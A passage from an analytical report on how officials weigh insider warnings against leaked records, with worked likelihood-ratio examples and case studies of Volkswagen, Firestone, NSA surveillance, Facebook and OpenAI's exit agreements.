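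An insider can do something similar without handing over a document. If he tells a committee that a particular team tested a particular model in August and that managers saw the result, the committee can ask the company for it, and a refusal would look bad. The committee still has only his word, and he might have invented the test, but the company could disprove a false claim about a test much more easily than it could disprove a fear.

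Officials should be wary of leaked records because the leaker may have been selective. He may pass on ten genuine messages and leave out an eleventh, in which the manager orders the engineers to fix the problem. The official doesn't know what else the leaker has, so she can't infer much from the absence of such an order.

### What a resignation can prove

Michael Spence asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers can identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. Suppose an able worker produces 2 units and a less able one produces 1, and each unit of education takes effort worth 0.5 to the able worker and 1 to the less able one. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The able worker studies because he earns an extra 1 for effort worth 0.75. The less able worker doesn't, because he would need effort worth 1.5 to earn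 the same extra 1. Employers can therefore rely on the qualification even if the course taught nothing useful. Education here is a costly signal, an act that people believe because it would be too burdensome for someone who did not mean it.

Giving up equity can work in the same way if a person who believes his own warning minds losing the shares less than a person who doesn't. That seems likely, because someone who thinks his employer might end the world may not want to profit from it, and may doubt that he would live to spend the money. Someone who only wanted publicity would be giving up a lot of money for it. Daniel Kokotajlo gave officials good reason to think he was sincere when he was prepared to lose his OpenAI equity in 2024 rather than promise not to criticise the company. The shares also have to be worth more than anything the person might gain by speaking out. Coxon's sacrifice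 is harder to judge by that measure, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

The workers in Spence's example know their own ability, so their choices reveal it. But a researcher who resigns over extinction risk doesn't know whether AI will kill everyone. He knows only that he believes it will, so his resignation is a costly signal of his sincerity but doesn't show that his claims about the technology are true.

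Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying has no consequences, to a verifiable record, where lying is impossible. Sworn testimony falls in between, because a witness can lie to Congress but can go to prison for it. That threat deters lies about events much better than lies about opinions. A prosecutor might be able to prove that a witness lied about attending a meeting, but could hardly prove that he lied about believing the risk was 10%.

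### An illustrative calculation

The likelihood ratio expresses these differences in numbers. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The figures below are made up for illustration.

Suppose an official gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a company kept testing a model it knew to be unsafe. When new evidence arrives, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio.

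First, suppose an employee warns her in general terms that the company is reckless. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance of hearing such a warning if the claim is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false, since some people at any AI company are worried. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so her odds rise to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%.

Now suppose that she receives a log instead, in which testers report a dangerous failure to a manager and he tells them to carry on. Even if the claim is true, such a log might not exist or might never leave the company, so she puts the chance of seeing one at 0.5. If the claim is false, she would almost never see one, so she puts the chance at 0.02. The first chance is 25 times the second, which raises her odds to 25 to 9, or a probability of about 74%. The log is more persuasive than the warning because an innocent company would so rarely produce one, even though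 a guilty company is slightly more likely to produce a warning than a log.

A careful official would allow for the chance that someone forged the log or that she misread it. Suppose that chance is 20%, and a forged or misread log has a 0.1 chance of appearing whether or not the claim is true. The chance of seeing the log is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.036 if it is false. The ratio drops to about 11.7, and the probability that the claim is true drops to about 56%.

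While that doubt remains, even a more shocking log, one that no innocent company could produce, would raise her estimate only to 70%. Getting the company to confirm that the original log was genuine would help her about as much, because reducing the doubt from 20% to 5% would raise her estimate from 56% to 69%.

The same arithmetic applies to a resignation. Suppose half the employees who might warn her have grudges or other motives unconnected with the truth, and have a 0.5 chance of speaking up whether or not the claim is true. The other half speak up only if they are alarmed, which has a 0.7 chance of happening if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Averaging the two groups gives the 0.6 and 0.4 used above. If only alarmed employees would resign and give up their shares, she can rule out the other motives when someone does so. The ratio then rises to 2.3 and her estimate to about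 21%.

| What the official receives | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Warning from someone who gives up equity | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 21% |
| Log, with a 20% chance that it is forged or misread | 0.42 | 0.036 | 11.7 | 56% |
| Log that is certainly genuine | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 74% |

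The log is strong evidence here partly because the claim is about something a company did, and companies write down much of what they do. If the claim were instead that AI will kill everyone within ten years, the log would be almost as likely to exist if that were false as if it were true, so it should hardly change her mind. Expert opinion, despite its faults, may be the best evidence she can get on a question like that.

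### A thousand signatures

Warnings are not independent of one another. If they were, and each multiplied an official's odds by 1.5, eight would multiply her odds by about 25, as much as the genuine log does. A thousand would multiply them by a number with 177 digits, which is far more certainty than an open letter could reasonably justify.

Like Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic, signatories aren't independent, and many sign after seeing who else has. Suppose a thousand employees sign because of a single rumour, which has a 0.6 chance of spreading if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Their letter should move the official to 14%, as far as one warning would. If five teams had each seen separate evidence of the same strength and everyone else had relied on their reports, she should move to about 46%. She would learn more by asking how many signatories saw a test themselves than by counting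 names.

The number of people who had the chance to sign also matters. A thousand names would be remarkable from a staff of 1,200, but not from a petition open to everyone on the internet. Counting records can mislead in the same way, since five logs from one faulty monitoring tool are only one piece of evidence.

### Uses of a record besides persuasion

An official may find a document useful even if it does not change her opinion, because it helps investigators work out what else to demand. A log has dates, names and file references, so a committee can ask for the test that came before it and the email that came after. The committee can also tell the company not to delete anything.

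She can also show the document to people who don't trust her source. A warning tends to lose force as it passes from person to person. The researcher convinces a staffer, who tells the senator, who tells a sceptical colleague that someone reliable is worried. The colleague has never met the researcher, but if the disclosure included a log, the colleague can read exactly what the staffer read.

American regulators have another reason to want records. Courts can strike down an agency's rule as "arbitrary and capricious", and they judge it mainly on the material the agency had when it made the rule. An agency that could cite only the fears of former employees would have trouble defending an expensive rule.

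An official who ignores a document is also easier to blame later. In August 2001 President Bush received an intelligence brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It gave no date or target, but it became a lasting embarrassment after the attacks of 11 September. A politician who ignored a general warning about AI can say afterwards that people were always issuing warnings. That excuse is much weaker if she had received a log.

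Fear of blame can also make officials avoid records. A minister who doesn't want to be responsible for a dangerous model may prefer an oral briefing or not ask for the test results. So the effect of a document may depend on whether other people know she has it. Sending it to several offices at once, or to a newspaper as well, makes it harder for her to deny receiving it.

### How officials responded in experiments

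All this concerns how officials ought to reason, or what incentives they have. Some researchers have tested what officials actually do with evidence.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with local politicians in Brazil. In the first, 764 officials, nearly half of them mayors, guessed how much an early childhood programme would improve children's thinking skills. The researchers then offered to sell them the result of a real study in exchange for tickets to a lottery for a trip to the United States. The officials offered tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for studies with larger samples. After seeing a result, they typically moved their estimate part of the way towards it, although about a quarter didn't change theirs at all.

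The second experiment tested whether evidence changes policy. The researchers invited a random group from 1,818 mayors at a conference to a 45-minute session on research into tax reminder letters. About 38% of those invited came. Fifteen to 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a town was sending the letters by 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32% of towns were sending them.

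The study doesn't show that evidence works better than advice, however. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation to send the letters, with no research behind it, might have worked just as well. No group of mayors received only a recommendation. The letters were also cheap and brought in money, and an organisation that the mayors trusted ran the conference. An official who receives an AI company's incident log may have to confront a powerful industry before she can act on it.

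*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) looked more closely at how people weigh results. It surveyed 400 people, mostly through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid staff. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, then did so again after seeing new results. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the respondent expected.

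The precision of a study should greatly affect how far an official changes her estimate. She might expect a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points, then read a study that puts the gain at 4. If the study is as precise as her own estimate, she should move halfway, to 3. If its variance (a measure of how uncertain it is) is four times as large, she should move only a fifth of the way, to 2.4. Vivalt and Coville found that people distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results. They ended up overconfident, and their range of plausible values was 31% narrower than the evidence justified. The policymakers weren't noticeably worse at this than the researchers, but they began with more confidence while knowing less about the programmes.

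An official may therefore put too much trust in a weak AI test result. Telling her how many times the testers ran the test would probably help, because respondents in the study handled sample sizes better than the equivalent confidence intervals (the range of values consistent with the data). They also changed their views more in response to good news than to bad. If officials respond to AI tests in the same way, a reassuring result would sway them more than an alarming one, though good news in the study meant only that an aid programme had worked well.

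The most discouraging results come from Denmark, where Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 city councillors tables of made-up figures and asked which of two suppliers performed better. In one table, 107 parents were satisfied with one school and 32 were not, while 47 were satisfied with another school and 9 were not. The second school did better, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77% at the first, but a hasty reader might choose the first because it had more satisfied parents.

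When the tables called the suppliers A and B, 73% to 77% of councillors answered correctly. Other councillors saw the same figures with the suppliers labelled public and private, a choice on which Danish parties disagree. Of these councillors, 84% to 98% answered correctly when the figures suited their views, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures went strongly against those views.

The researchers then gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures, all favouring the same supplier. They expected prior opinions to matter less with more rows, but opinions seemed to matter more. This finding is much weaker than the first, because only one of the comparisons was statistically significant. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, were also more hopeful than their data might suggest. They wrote in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few Danish politicians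 could keep denying clear evidence for long and still get elected.

Hjort and colleagues found little sign of this bias in Brazil, probably because early childhood programmes didn't divide the mayors the way privatisation divided the Danes. If that is right, records about AI will persuade more officials as long as views on AI don't follow party lines. Trump's talk of a "conspiracy" to restrain AI is a bad sign, because a legislator who shares his view may interpret a log that embarrasses an AI company quite differently.

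None of these experiments concerned AI, but a direct test would be fairly easy to design. A researcher could randomly assign each legislator's office to receive a signed warning, an incident log about the same event, or both, and count how many offices in each group wrote to the company or asked for a hearing. That would supply the comparison missing from the Brazilian study.

### How whistleblowers' cases turn out

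Research on whistleblowers is closer to the AI cases because it concerns insiders who reported their own organisations. However, it is harder to interpret because whistleblowers are not randomly assigned.

In *Whistleblowing in the World* (2017), Apaza and Chang argue that five things affect whether whistleblowing works: whether the person reports inside or outside the organisation, media coverage, documentation of evidence, retaliation and legal protection. They first published this framework in 2011, and the book applies it to cases in Peru, South Korea, Thailand and the United States. In the Peruvian case, the evidence included videos of illegal activity and thousands of pages that went to Congress and the public prosecutor. According to Apaza's chapter on the case, big reforms followed even though the whistleblower had no legal protection and lost their job.

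In all four cases the authorities punished prominent people. Strong documents may have helped in each, but without failed complaints for comparison, a reader can't tell whether well-documented complaints fail less often than others.

Apaza and Chang also cite interviews in which 44% of people who had reported outside their organisation thought it had changed its practices as a result, against 27% of those who had reported inside. Some of the difference may be due to stronger evidence rather than to reporting outside, since other studies they cite found that people with stronger evidence are more likely to go outside. The figures also depend on the whistleblowers' own judgement of what they had achieved.

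The best numbers come from American financial fraud. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) describes an early version of a study of all 1,133 actions that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department brought for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2012. Employee whistleblowers were involved in 145 of them. After allowing for the seriousness of the fraud and other differences, the researchers found that when there was a whistleblower, penalties on companies were about $77 million higher and prison sentences for employees were almost 22 months longer.

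The cases with whistleblowers also took about ten months longer from start to finish. The researchers had thought an insider might speed things up by giving investigators a "road map", but apparently an insider also gives them more to investigate. The published version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018), again found higher penalties and longer prison sentences, and also found that regulators opened proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved.

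These results show that insiders are useful to regulators, but the results don't separate whistleblowers who brought documents from those who gave only their own account. The data also leave out every complaint that regulators ignored, where a difference between the two groups might be easiest to see. Employees may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, and the researchers' adjustments may not fully account for this.

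Financial regulators also had a legal ground, meaning an existing duty or power that lets an official act once someone has established a fact. Officials dealing with AI often lack one. Publishing false accounts was already illegal, so an accountant who could point to the false entry gave the regulator a case. In most of the United States, an engineer who proves that her company kept testing a dangerous model may not have proved that it broke any law.

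## What did documents change in past regulatory fights?

The disputes over Volkswagen's diesel cars, Firestone's tyres, the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Facebook's effect on teenagers all involved both warnings and records. Officials had very different powers in the four disputes, and much clearer legal grounds in some than in others.

### Volkswagen's diesels

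American regulators had the clearest legal ground against Volkswagen. A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States. The agency can't certify a car with a "defeat device", which weakens its emission controls in normal driving, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Regulators could therefore show that a carmaker had broken the law by proving that its car had such a device.

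Engineers had complained for years that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre confirmed this with road tests. But in practice European emissions limits applied only to the laboratory test, and national regulators took no action against Volkswagen.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, then commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels on American roads: a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 (described in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*). The researchers drove the cars with measuring equipment on board and reported in May 2014 that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Faulty equipment or unfairly hard routes should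 have made the BMW do badly too, so its result made an innocent explanation for the Volkswagens much less likely.

The California Air Resources Board and the EPA investigated Volkswagen, which denied the allegations for more than a year, according to EHS Today's *EPA: Volkswagen Deliberately Tried to Evade Clean Air Standards*. In December 2014 the company recalled cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem, but the board tested updated cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much. The agencies then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the excess pollution.

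Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had defeat devices, software that monitored the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. The admission covered three generations of engine, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, puts the number of cars at nearly half a million, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions at up to 40 times the standard.

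The notice came 16 months after the university's report. Regulators had been certifying these cars since the 2009 models without noticing a problem, so they probably would not have caught Volkswagen by then without the road tests. But the tests showed only that the cars polluted too much. The proof of cheating came from Volkswagen itself, which could not sell its 2016 models without the regulators' approval. The regulators kept that leverage afterwards. In January 2016 California rejected Volkswagen's plan to repair its 2-litre diesels, and the EPA agreed (EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*).

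### Firestone's tyres

A regulator can also fail to act when it has legal grounds and good evidence. In the summer of 1998 Samuel Boyden, a researcher at State Farm, the largest American car insurer, took four calls from claims staff about Firestone ATX tyres that had lost their tread. He looked through older claims and found more. On 22 July he emailed a list of 21 failures to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety. Fourteen involved Ford Explorers, and two people had died. The House Committee on Commerce (2001) published his account with its hearings on the tyres.

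Nobody at NHTSA replied. An employee reviewed the list, decided it needed no further work and filed it. Boyden called about it in mid-1999 and again that December, by which time he had about 45 more cases, but NHTSA had no record of his calls. In August 2000, when reporters asked about State Farm's warning, the official who supervised defect investigations told the Los Angeles Times (2000), "That's news to me."

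NHTSA's administrator, Sue Bailey, defended the decision before the committee. She said that Firestone had made about 47 million of the tyres by the end of 1999 and that NHTSA itself had received only 46 reports about them in nine years. Any tyre can fail, so she did not think 21 claims over about eight years justified an investigation.

This was the wrong comparison, because drivers seldom complain to a government agency about a tyre, so NHTSA could expect few reports even about a dangerous one. Boyden could compare Firestone's tyres with other makes in the same claims, and he told the committee he had seen no such trend with any other tyre. State Farm insured only about a fifth of American drivers, and its staff reported only the claims that struck them as unusual, so his 21 cases were probably a small part of the total.

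NHTSA also had the power to act. Bailey agreed that it could have begun an assessment in 1998 if the data had shown a trend. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, reminded the committee that the agency had once opened an investigation after a single complaint.

On 7 February 2000 KHOU, a Houston television station, broadcast a story that highlighted two deaths and alluded to others. KHOU never gave NHTSA the details the agency asked for, but drivers, lawyers and other news outlets began sending in their own reports, and the count rose quickly.

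| Date in 2000 | Complaints | Reported deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May | 90 | 4 | NHTSA opened an investigation |
| 1 August | 193 | 21 | Three days later NHTSA suggested a recall |
| 9 August | over 300 | 46 | Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, about 6.5 million of them still in use |
| 31 August | 1,400 | 88 | The House held its first hearing a week later |

State Farm's list had no effect, although officials could check it. A broadcast that gave them little to check prompted other people to send in hundreds of records. Firestone's own files also mattered. The company had more than 1,600 claims and lawsuits over the recalled tyres, and in late July Ford analysed the claims and linked the tyres to 46 deaths.

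When Firestone announced the recall, neither the company nor NHTSA knew why the treads were coming off, and the law didn't require them to know. According to *Don't TREAD on Me* (McDonald, 2001), courts had held that the government could establish a defect by showing a "significant" number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number. The manufacturer then had to prove that something else was to blame. NHTSA's investigators therefore knew roughly how much evidence they needed.

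Congress responded with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which President Clinton signed on 1 November, 12 weeks after the recall. The hearings had exposed a gap in the law. Ford had replaced Firestone tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999 without telling NHTSA, because the law covered only campaigns in the United States. The TREAD Act (2000) requires manufacturers to report such foreign campaigns within five working days. They must also report claims of death and serious injury, and anyone who conceals a lethal defect by misleading the government can go to prison for up to 15 years.

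McDonald thinks Congress acted in haste so that members would have a "pro-consumer" law to show voters at the November elections. He was a lawyer for Volkswagen of America and so had a professional interest in lighter rules, but the dates support his view. The House and Senate passed the bill on consecutive days, less than a month before the elections. The elections explain the speed well, but not why the law dealt with foreign recalls and injury claims, which the committee had learned about from company records and testimony.

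### The NSA's surveillance

In the disputes over the NSA, the government was judging its own conduct. In December 2005 The New York Times reported that President George W. Bush had let the agency monitor some international communications of people in the United States without warrants. The next month Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, took internal company documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The documents described a locked room in AT&T's San Francisco building where, according to the EFF, the NSA could access customers' emails and other internet traffic.

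J. Scott Marcus, a former technology adviser to the Federal Communications Commission, examined Klein's evidence and supported it in a court declaration (EFF's *Whistleblower Declaration and Other Key Documents Released to Public*). AT&T itself helped authenticate the papers by asking the court to make the EFF return them. The EFF also had good legal grounds, because existing law let customers sue a company that helped with illegal wiretapping. In summer 2006, a judge refused to dismiss the EFF's lawsuit, although the government argued that hearing it would reveal state secrets.

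In July 2008 Congress passed a law protecting telephone companies from such lawsuits, even over what they had already done. The attorney general only had to certify that the surveillance had not happened, that it was legal or that the president had authorised it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont had warned that such protection would encourage companies to break the law again, E-Commerce Times reported in *AT&T Tech Paints Stark Picture of NSA Telecom Spying*.

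The EFF, which represented the customers, maintains that Congress acted because of its victories in court. It may overstate its own importance, since dozens of similar lawsuits were under way and intelligence officials were worried that the companies would stop cooperating. But a bill to protect companies from lawsuits would have been much less urgent if the lawsuits had been failing. On the scale of official response, Klein's papers contributed to binding law, but the law favoured the company he had exposed.

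Congress had less evidence about another NSA programme, which collected records of Americans' telephone calls. In May 2006 USA Today, citing unnamed sources, reported that three telephone companies were supplying the records. Two of them denied it, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm their involvement. William Binney, who had left the NSA in 2001 after more than thirty years, also said publicly that the agency was gathering data on Americans' calls. Neither he nor the newspaper produced an order or a contract.

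Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose documents were secret, so they could not say all they knew. On 26 May 2011, the Senate was about to extend the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, for four years. Wyden told his colleagues that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011)). He and Udall had written an amendment to require the attorney general to publish the interpretation.

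The Senate never voted on the amendment, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2011), and extended the law that day. Wyden got only the promise of a committee hearing. In September he and Udall tried again with a letter to the attorney general, predicting that Americans would "inevitably" find out (Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* (2011)).

Some of the senators who ignored these warnings could have read the evidence. The amendment, quoted in emptywheel's *Wyden and Udall Want Obama to Admit to Secret Collection Program* (2011), mentions a secret report that the intelligence committees of both chambers had received on 2 February 2011. Because members of Congress could not discuss the report in public or show it to voters, it put very little pressure on them.

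On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a secret court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. It required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls, including calls within the United States. In March, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told Senator Ron Wyden in an open hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. He acknowledged the programme the day after the order was published.

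The order also made it possible to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to another NSA programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency had monitored them. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary, so it could now show that the NSA was collecting its records. It sued within a week, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme.

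Congress took two years to act. A House proposal to defund the programme failed 205 to 217 in July 2013, and a reform bill stalled in the Senate in November 2014. On 2 June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. After that, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request them using a specific search term.

The order Snowden leaked was one of several causes. The four-year extension that Wyden had opposed ran out on 1 June 2015, so the whole power would lapse if Congress did nothing. An official oversight board had also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, which made it easier to give up. Snowden also exposed programmes that the agencies valued more. One of them collects foreigners' messages from American internet companies, and Congress renewed the authority for it in 2018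 and again in 2024.

*When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention* (2013), a Common Dreams opinion piece from the following month, suggested another effect of the disclosure. It said the senators' first warning had been right, so people should listen when they hinted at something else. A record that confirms one warning can make a person's later warnings more believable, even if no records support them.

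### Facebook's internal research

Former insiders had been criticising Facebook for years before anyone published its research on teenagers. Sean Parker, the company's first president, said in 2017 that God only knew what Facebook was doing to children's brains. Tim Kendall, its former director of monetisation, told a House subcommittee in 2020 that the company had set out to make its service addictive. Legislators heard from such critics at hearings and quoted them, but passed no law.

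In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the newspaper began publishing articles about them in September. Facebook's researchers had written on one slide that its Instagram app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

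Facebook confirmed that the research was genuine by publishing two of the slide decks with its own notes. It objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that for most difficulties, more of the girls surveyed thought Instagram helped than thought it did harm. The objection had some force, because the researchers had asked girls for their opinions, not measured Instagram's effect on them. The slides were good evidence of what staff had told their managers, but weaker evidence of how Instagram affected teenagers.

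Facebook itself acted first, pausing its plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks. Haugen testified in the Senate on 5 October. The following February, the two senators who had led that hearing introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. A federal law of May 2025 makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, but Haugen's files were not about that issue. Children's privacy online still depended mainly on a law from 1998.

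States had more legal grounds to act. A group of attorneys general opened an investigation in November 2021, and two years later 33 states sued Meta, formerly Facebook, in federal court. They relied on their own consumer protection laws and on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998.

Legislators in Britain and the European Union were already at work when Haugen's evidence appeared. The British government published a draft of its Online Safety Bill in May 2021. Haugen appeared before the parliamentary committee examining it that October, and the bill became law two years later. The European Commission proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020, nine months before the first article about the files, and the proposal already included duties to assess risks and to give researchers data. Haugen may have strengthened supporters' resolve and influenced details, but Britain and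 the EU would probably have passed similar laws without her.

An earlier leak about Facebook helps explain the American result. In March 2018 newspapers reported, using documents from a former Cambridge Analytica employee, that the consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook had promised the Federal Trade Commission in 2012 that it would protect users' privacy, and the agency could punish it for breaking that promise. In July 2019 the agency fined Facebook $5 billion. No comparable promise or federal law covered Instagram's effect on teenagers' body image.

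### What separated action from inaction

| Record | Who supported or confirmed it | Legal ground | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm's list, 1998 | Nobody outside State Farm at the time | Power to investigate and order recalls | Nothing for 21 months, then an investigation after a television report |
| Klein's papers, 2006 | A former federal adviser, and in effect AT&T | Wiretapping laws | A law protecting the companies, about two and a half years later |
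| Snowden's court order, 2013 | The director of national intelligence | The text of the Patriot Act | The USA FREEDOM Act, after two years |
| Volkswagen road tests, 2014 | California's regulator, then Volkswagen | The Clean Air Act | A notice of violation, after 16 months |
| Haugen's files, 2021 | Facebook | None in US federal law for the main harm | Hearings and state lawsuits, but no federal law on that harm by the end of 2025 |

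Legal grounds for action helped a great deal but were not enough. NHTSA had them in 1998 but filed State Farm's list without acting on it. Klein's supporters had them until Congress took them away. Where a law already covered the conduct, officials only had to establish a fact, such as whether a car had a defeat device. Haugen's supporters had no such law, so they had to win a majority in both chambers to pass one, which opponents could prevent simply by delaying.

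Whether outsiders could see the record mattered at least as much. The intelligence committees had a secret report on the use of the Patriot Act more than two years before Snowden's leak, and NHTSA had Boyden's email for a year and a half before KHOU's broadcast. In both cases officials acted after the public found out, probably in part because they feared blame.

Most arguments over whether a record was genuine ended when the accused party confirmed that it was. Clapper did so within a day and Facebook within weeks, but Volkswagen resisted for more than a year. State Farm's list had no such confirmation. In August 2000, a Firestone spokeswoman was still denying that the company had received any formal report from the insurer (Insurance Journal, 2000).

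Deadlines also made a difference. Volkswagen needed approval for its 2016 cars, part of the Patriot Act was about to expire, and members of Congress wanted a tyre law before an election, so in each case someone would lose by waiting. American legislators considering Haugen's files had no such deadline, and they were the only ones who never finished their work. Deadlines may be the easiest condition to overlook because they are usually unrelated to the disclosure.

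The evidence was strong in both NSA cases, but the outcome also seems to have depended on who would have to give something up. Congress ended the collection of telephone records, which the oversight board had found to be of little use, but protected the companies that had helped with wiretapping, which the intelligence agencies considered essential.

### The problem with famous cases

These cases are well known largely because they ended in an investigation, a scandal or a law. Tobacco, the Boeing 737 MAX and nuclear power in the 1970s could be added to the list, but people remember them for much the same reason. Someone who studied only famous cases would conclude that documents usually work, because cases in which documents changed little are less likely to become famous.

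Wyden's 2011 speech has the same weakness. He described four secret programmes that had been exposed, from the CIA's spying on Americans to Bush's wiretapping, and argued from them that secret interpretations of the law always come out. The interpretation he had in mind did come out. But he could not have included a programme that was still secret, so his examples could not show how often programmes stay secret.

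NHTSA's ordinary work gives a better idea of the odds, because auditors have looked at complaints that did not lead to recalls as well as those that did. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002) found that the agency received more than 34,000 complaints a year and opened about 67 investigations, or roughly one for every 500 complaints. Many complaints were trivial or concerned the same defect, so this is not a success rate for good evidence. But each reviewer had only about 12 minutes to read a complaint, search for similar ones and decide whether to recommend an investigation. Bailey told the House committee that more than half of the investigations NHTSA opened ended in a recall.

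The auditors also found that the agency treated similar evidence differently. It opened an investigation after three complaints in a year about broken coil springs in one vehicle's front suspension, but not after three complaints in four months about broken torsion bars, another suspension part, in a minivan. Over nine years it received 153 complaints of fire, smoke or melting in the steering columns of two models, but it never began an investigation, although its own analysts recommended one. Few people have heard of those steering columns, even though the complaints were as much a record as Boyden's list.

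Requiring more records did not ensure that regulators caught safety defects. After the TREAD Act, manufacturers had to send NHTSA regular reports, but a second audit, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), found that the agency largely trusted them to report properly. Some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid recording a fire. In June 2007, General Motors gave NHTSA a state trooper's report that named the ignition switch of a Chevrolet Cobalt as a possible reason why the airbags had not opened in a fatal crash. Two NHTSA employees read the report, but neither noted the possible link to the switch. That November, the agency decided not to investigate the airbags and did not record why. General Motors began recalling the cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had accepted 114 death claims.

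Another Facebook whistleblower, the data scientist Sophie Zhang, left the company in 2020 and went public with internal documents in April 2021, five months before the first articles on Haugen's. Her documents concerned fake accounts that supported politicians in countries such as Honduras and Azerbaijan. American legislators gave her far less attention than they gave Haugen, possibly because the harm was abroad, while Haugen's documents concerned their constituents' children.

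Famous cases can also mislead because official action often brings documents to light, and people looking back may assume the documents were known from the start. For example, House committee investigators found a 1999 memo recording that Firestone's lawyers had reservations about replacing tyres in Saudi Arabia, partly because the US government might have to be told. The memo is one of the most damaging documents in the case, but the committee obtained it after the recall, so it can't have caused the recall.

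Comparing two moments within one dispute avoids some of these difficulties. NHTSA faced the same tyres in 1998 and 2000, but by 2000 many more people had died in crashes, so publicity was not the only change. The telephone records case is a cleaner comparison. Congress was considering the same law and much the same programme in 2011 and 2013, and Wyden was making the same argument. He could not get a vote on his amendment in 2011, but in 2013, seven weeks after The Guardian published the court order, the House came within 12 votes of cutting off the programme's funding.

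## What have leaked memos and messages from AI companies led to?

Since 2024, officials have had several chances to act on internal documents and chat records from AI companies. The disclosures concerned OpenAI's treatment of departing staff, Meta's rules for its chatbots, a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT, and a warning that OpenAI was not watching its models closely enough.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

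On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had departing employees sign a promise never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging the agreement would break it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put his equity at nearly $2 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth.

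According to Business Insider, Altman confirmed the next day that the clause was real. He said that he had not known about it, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the company would drop the clause.

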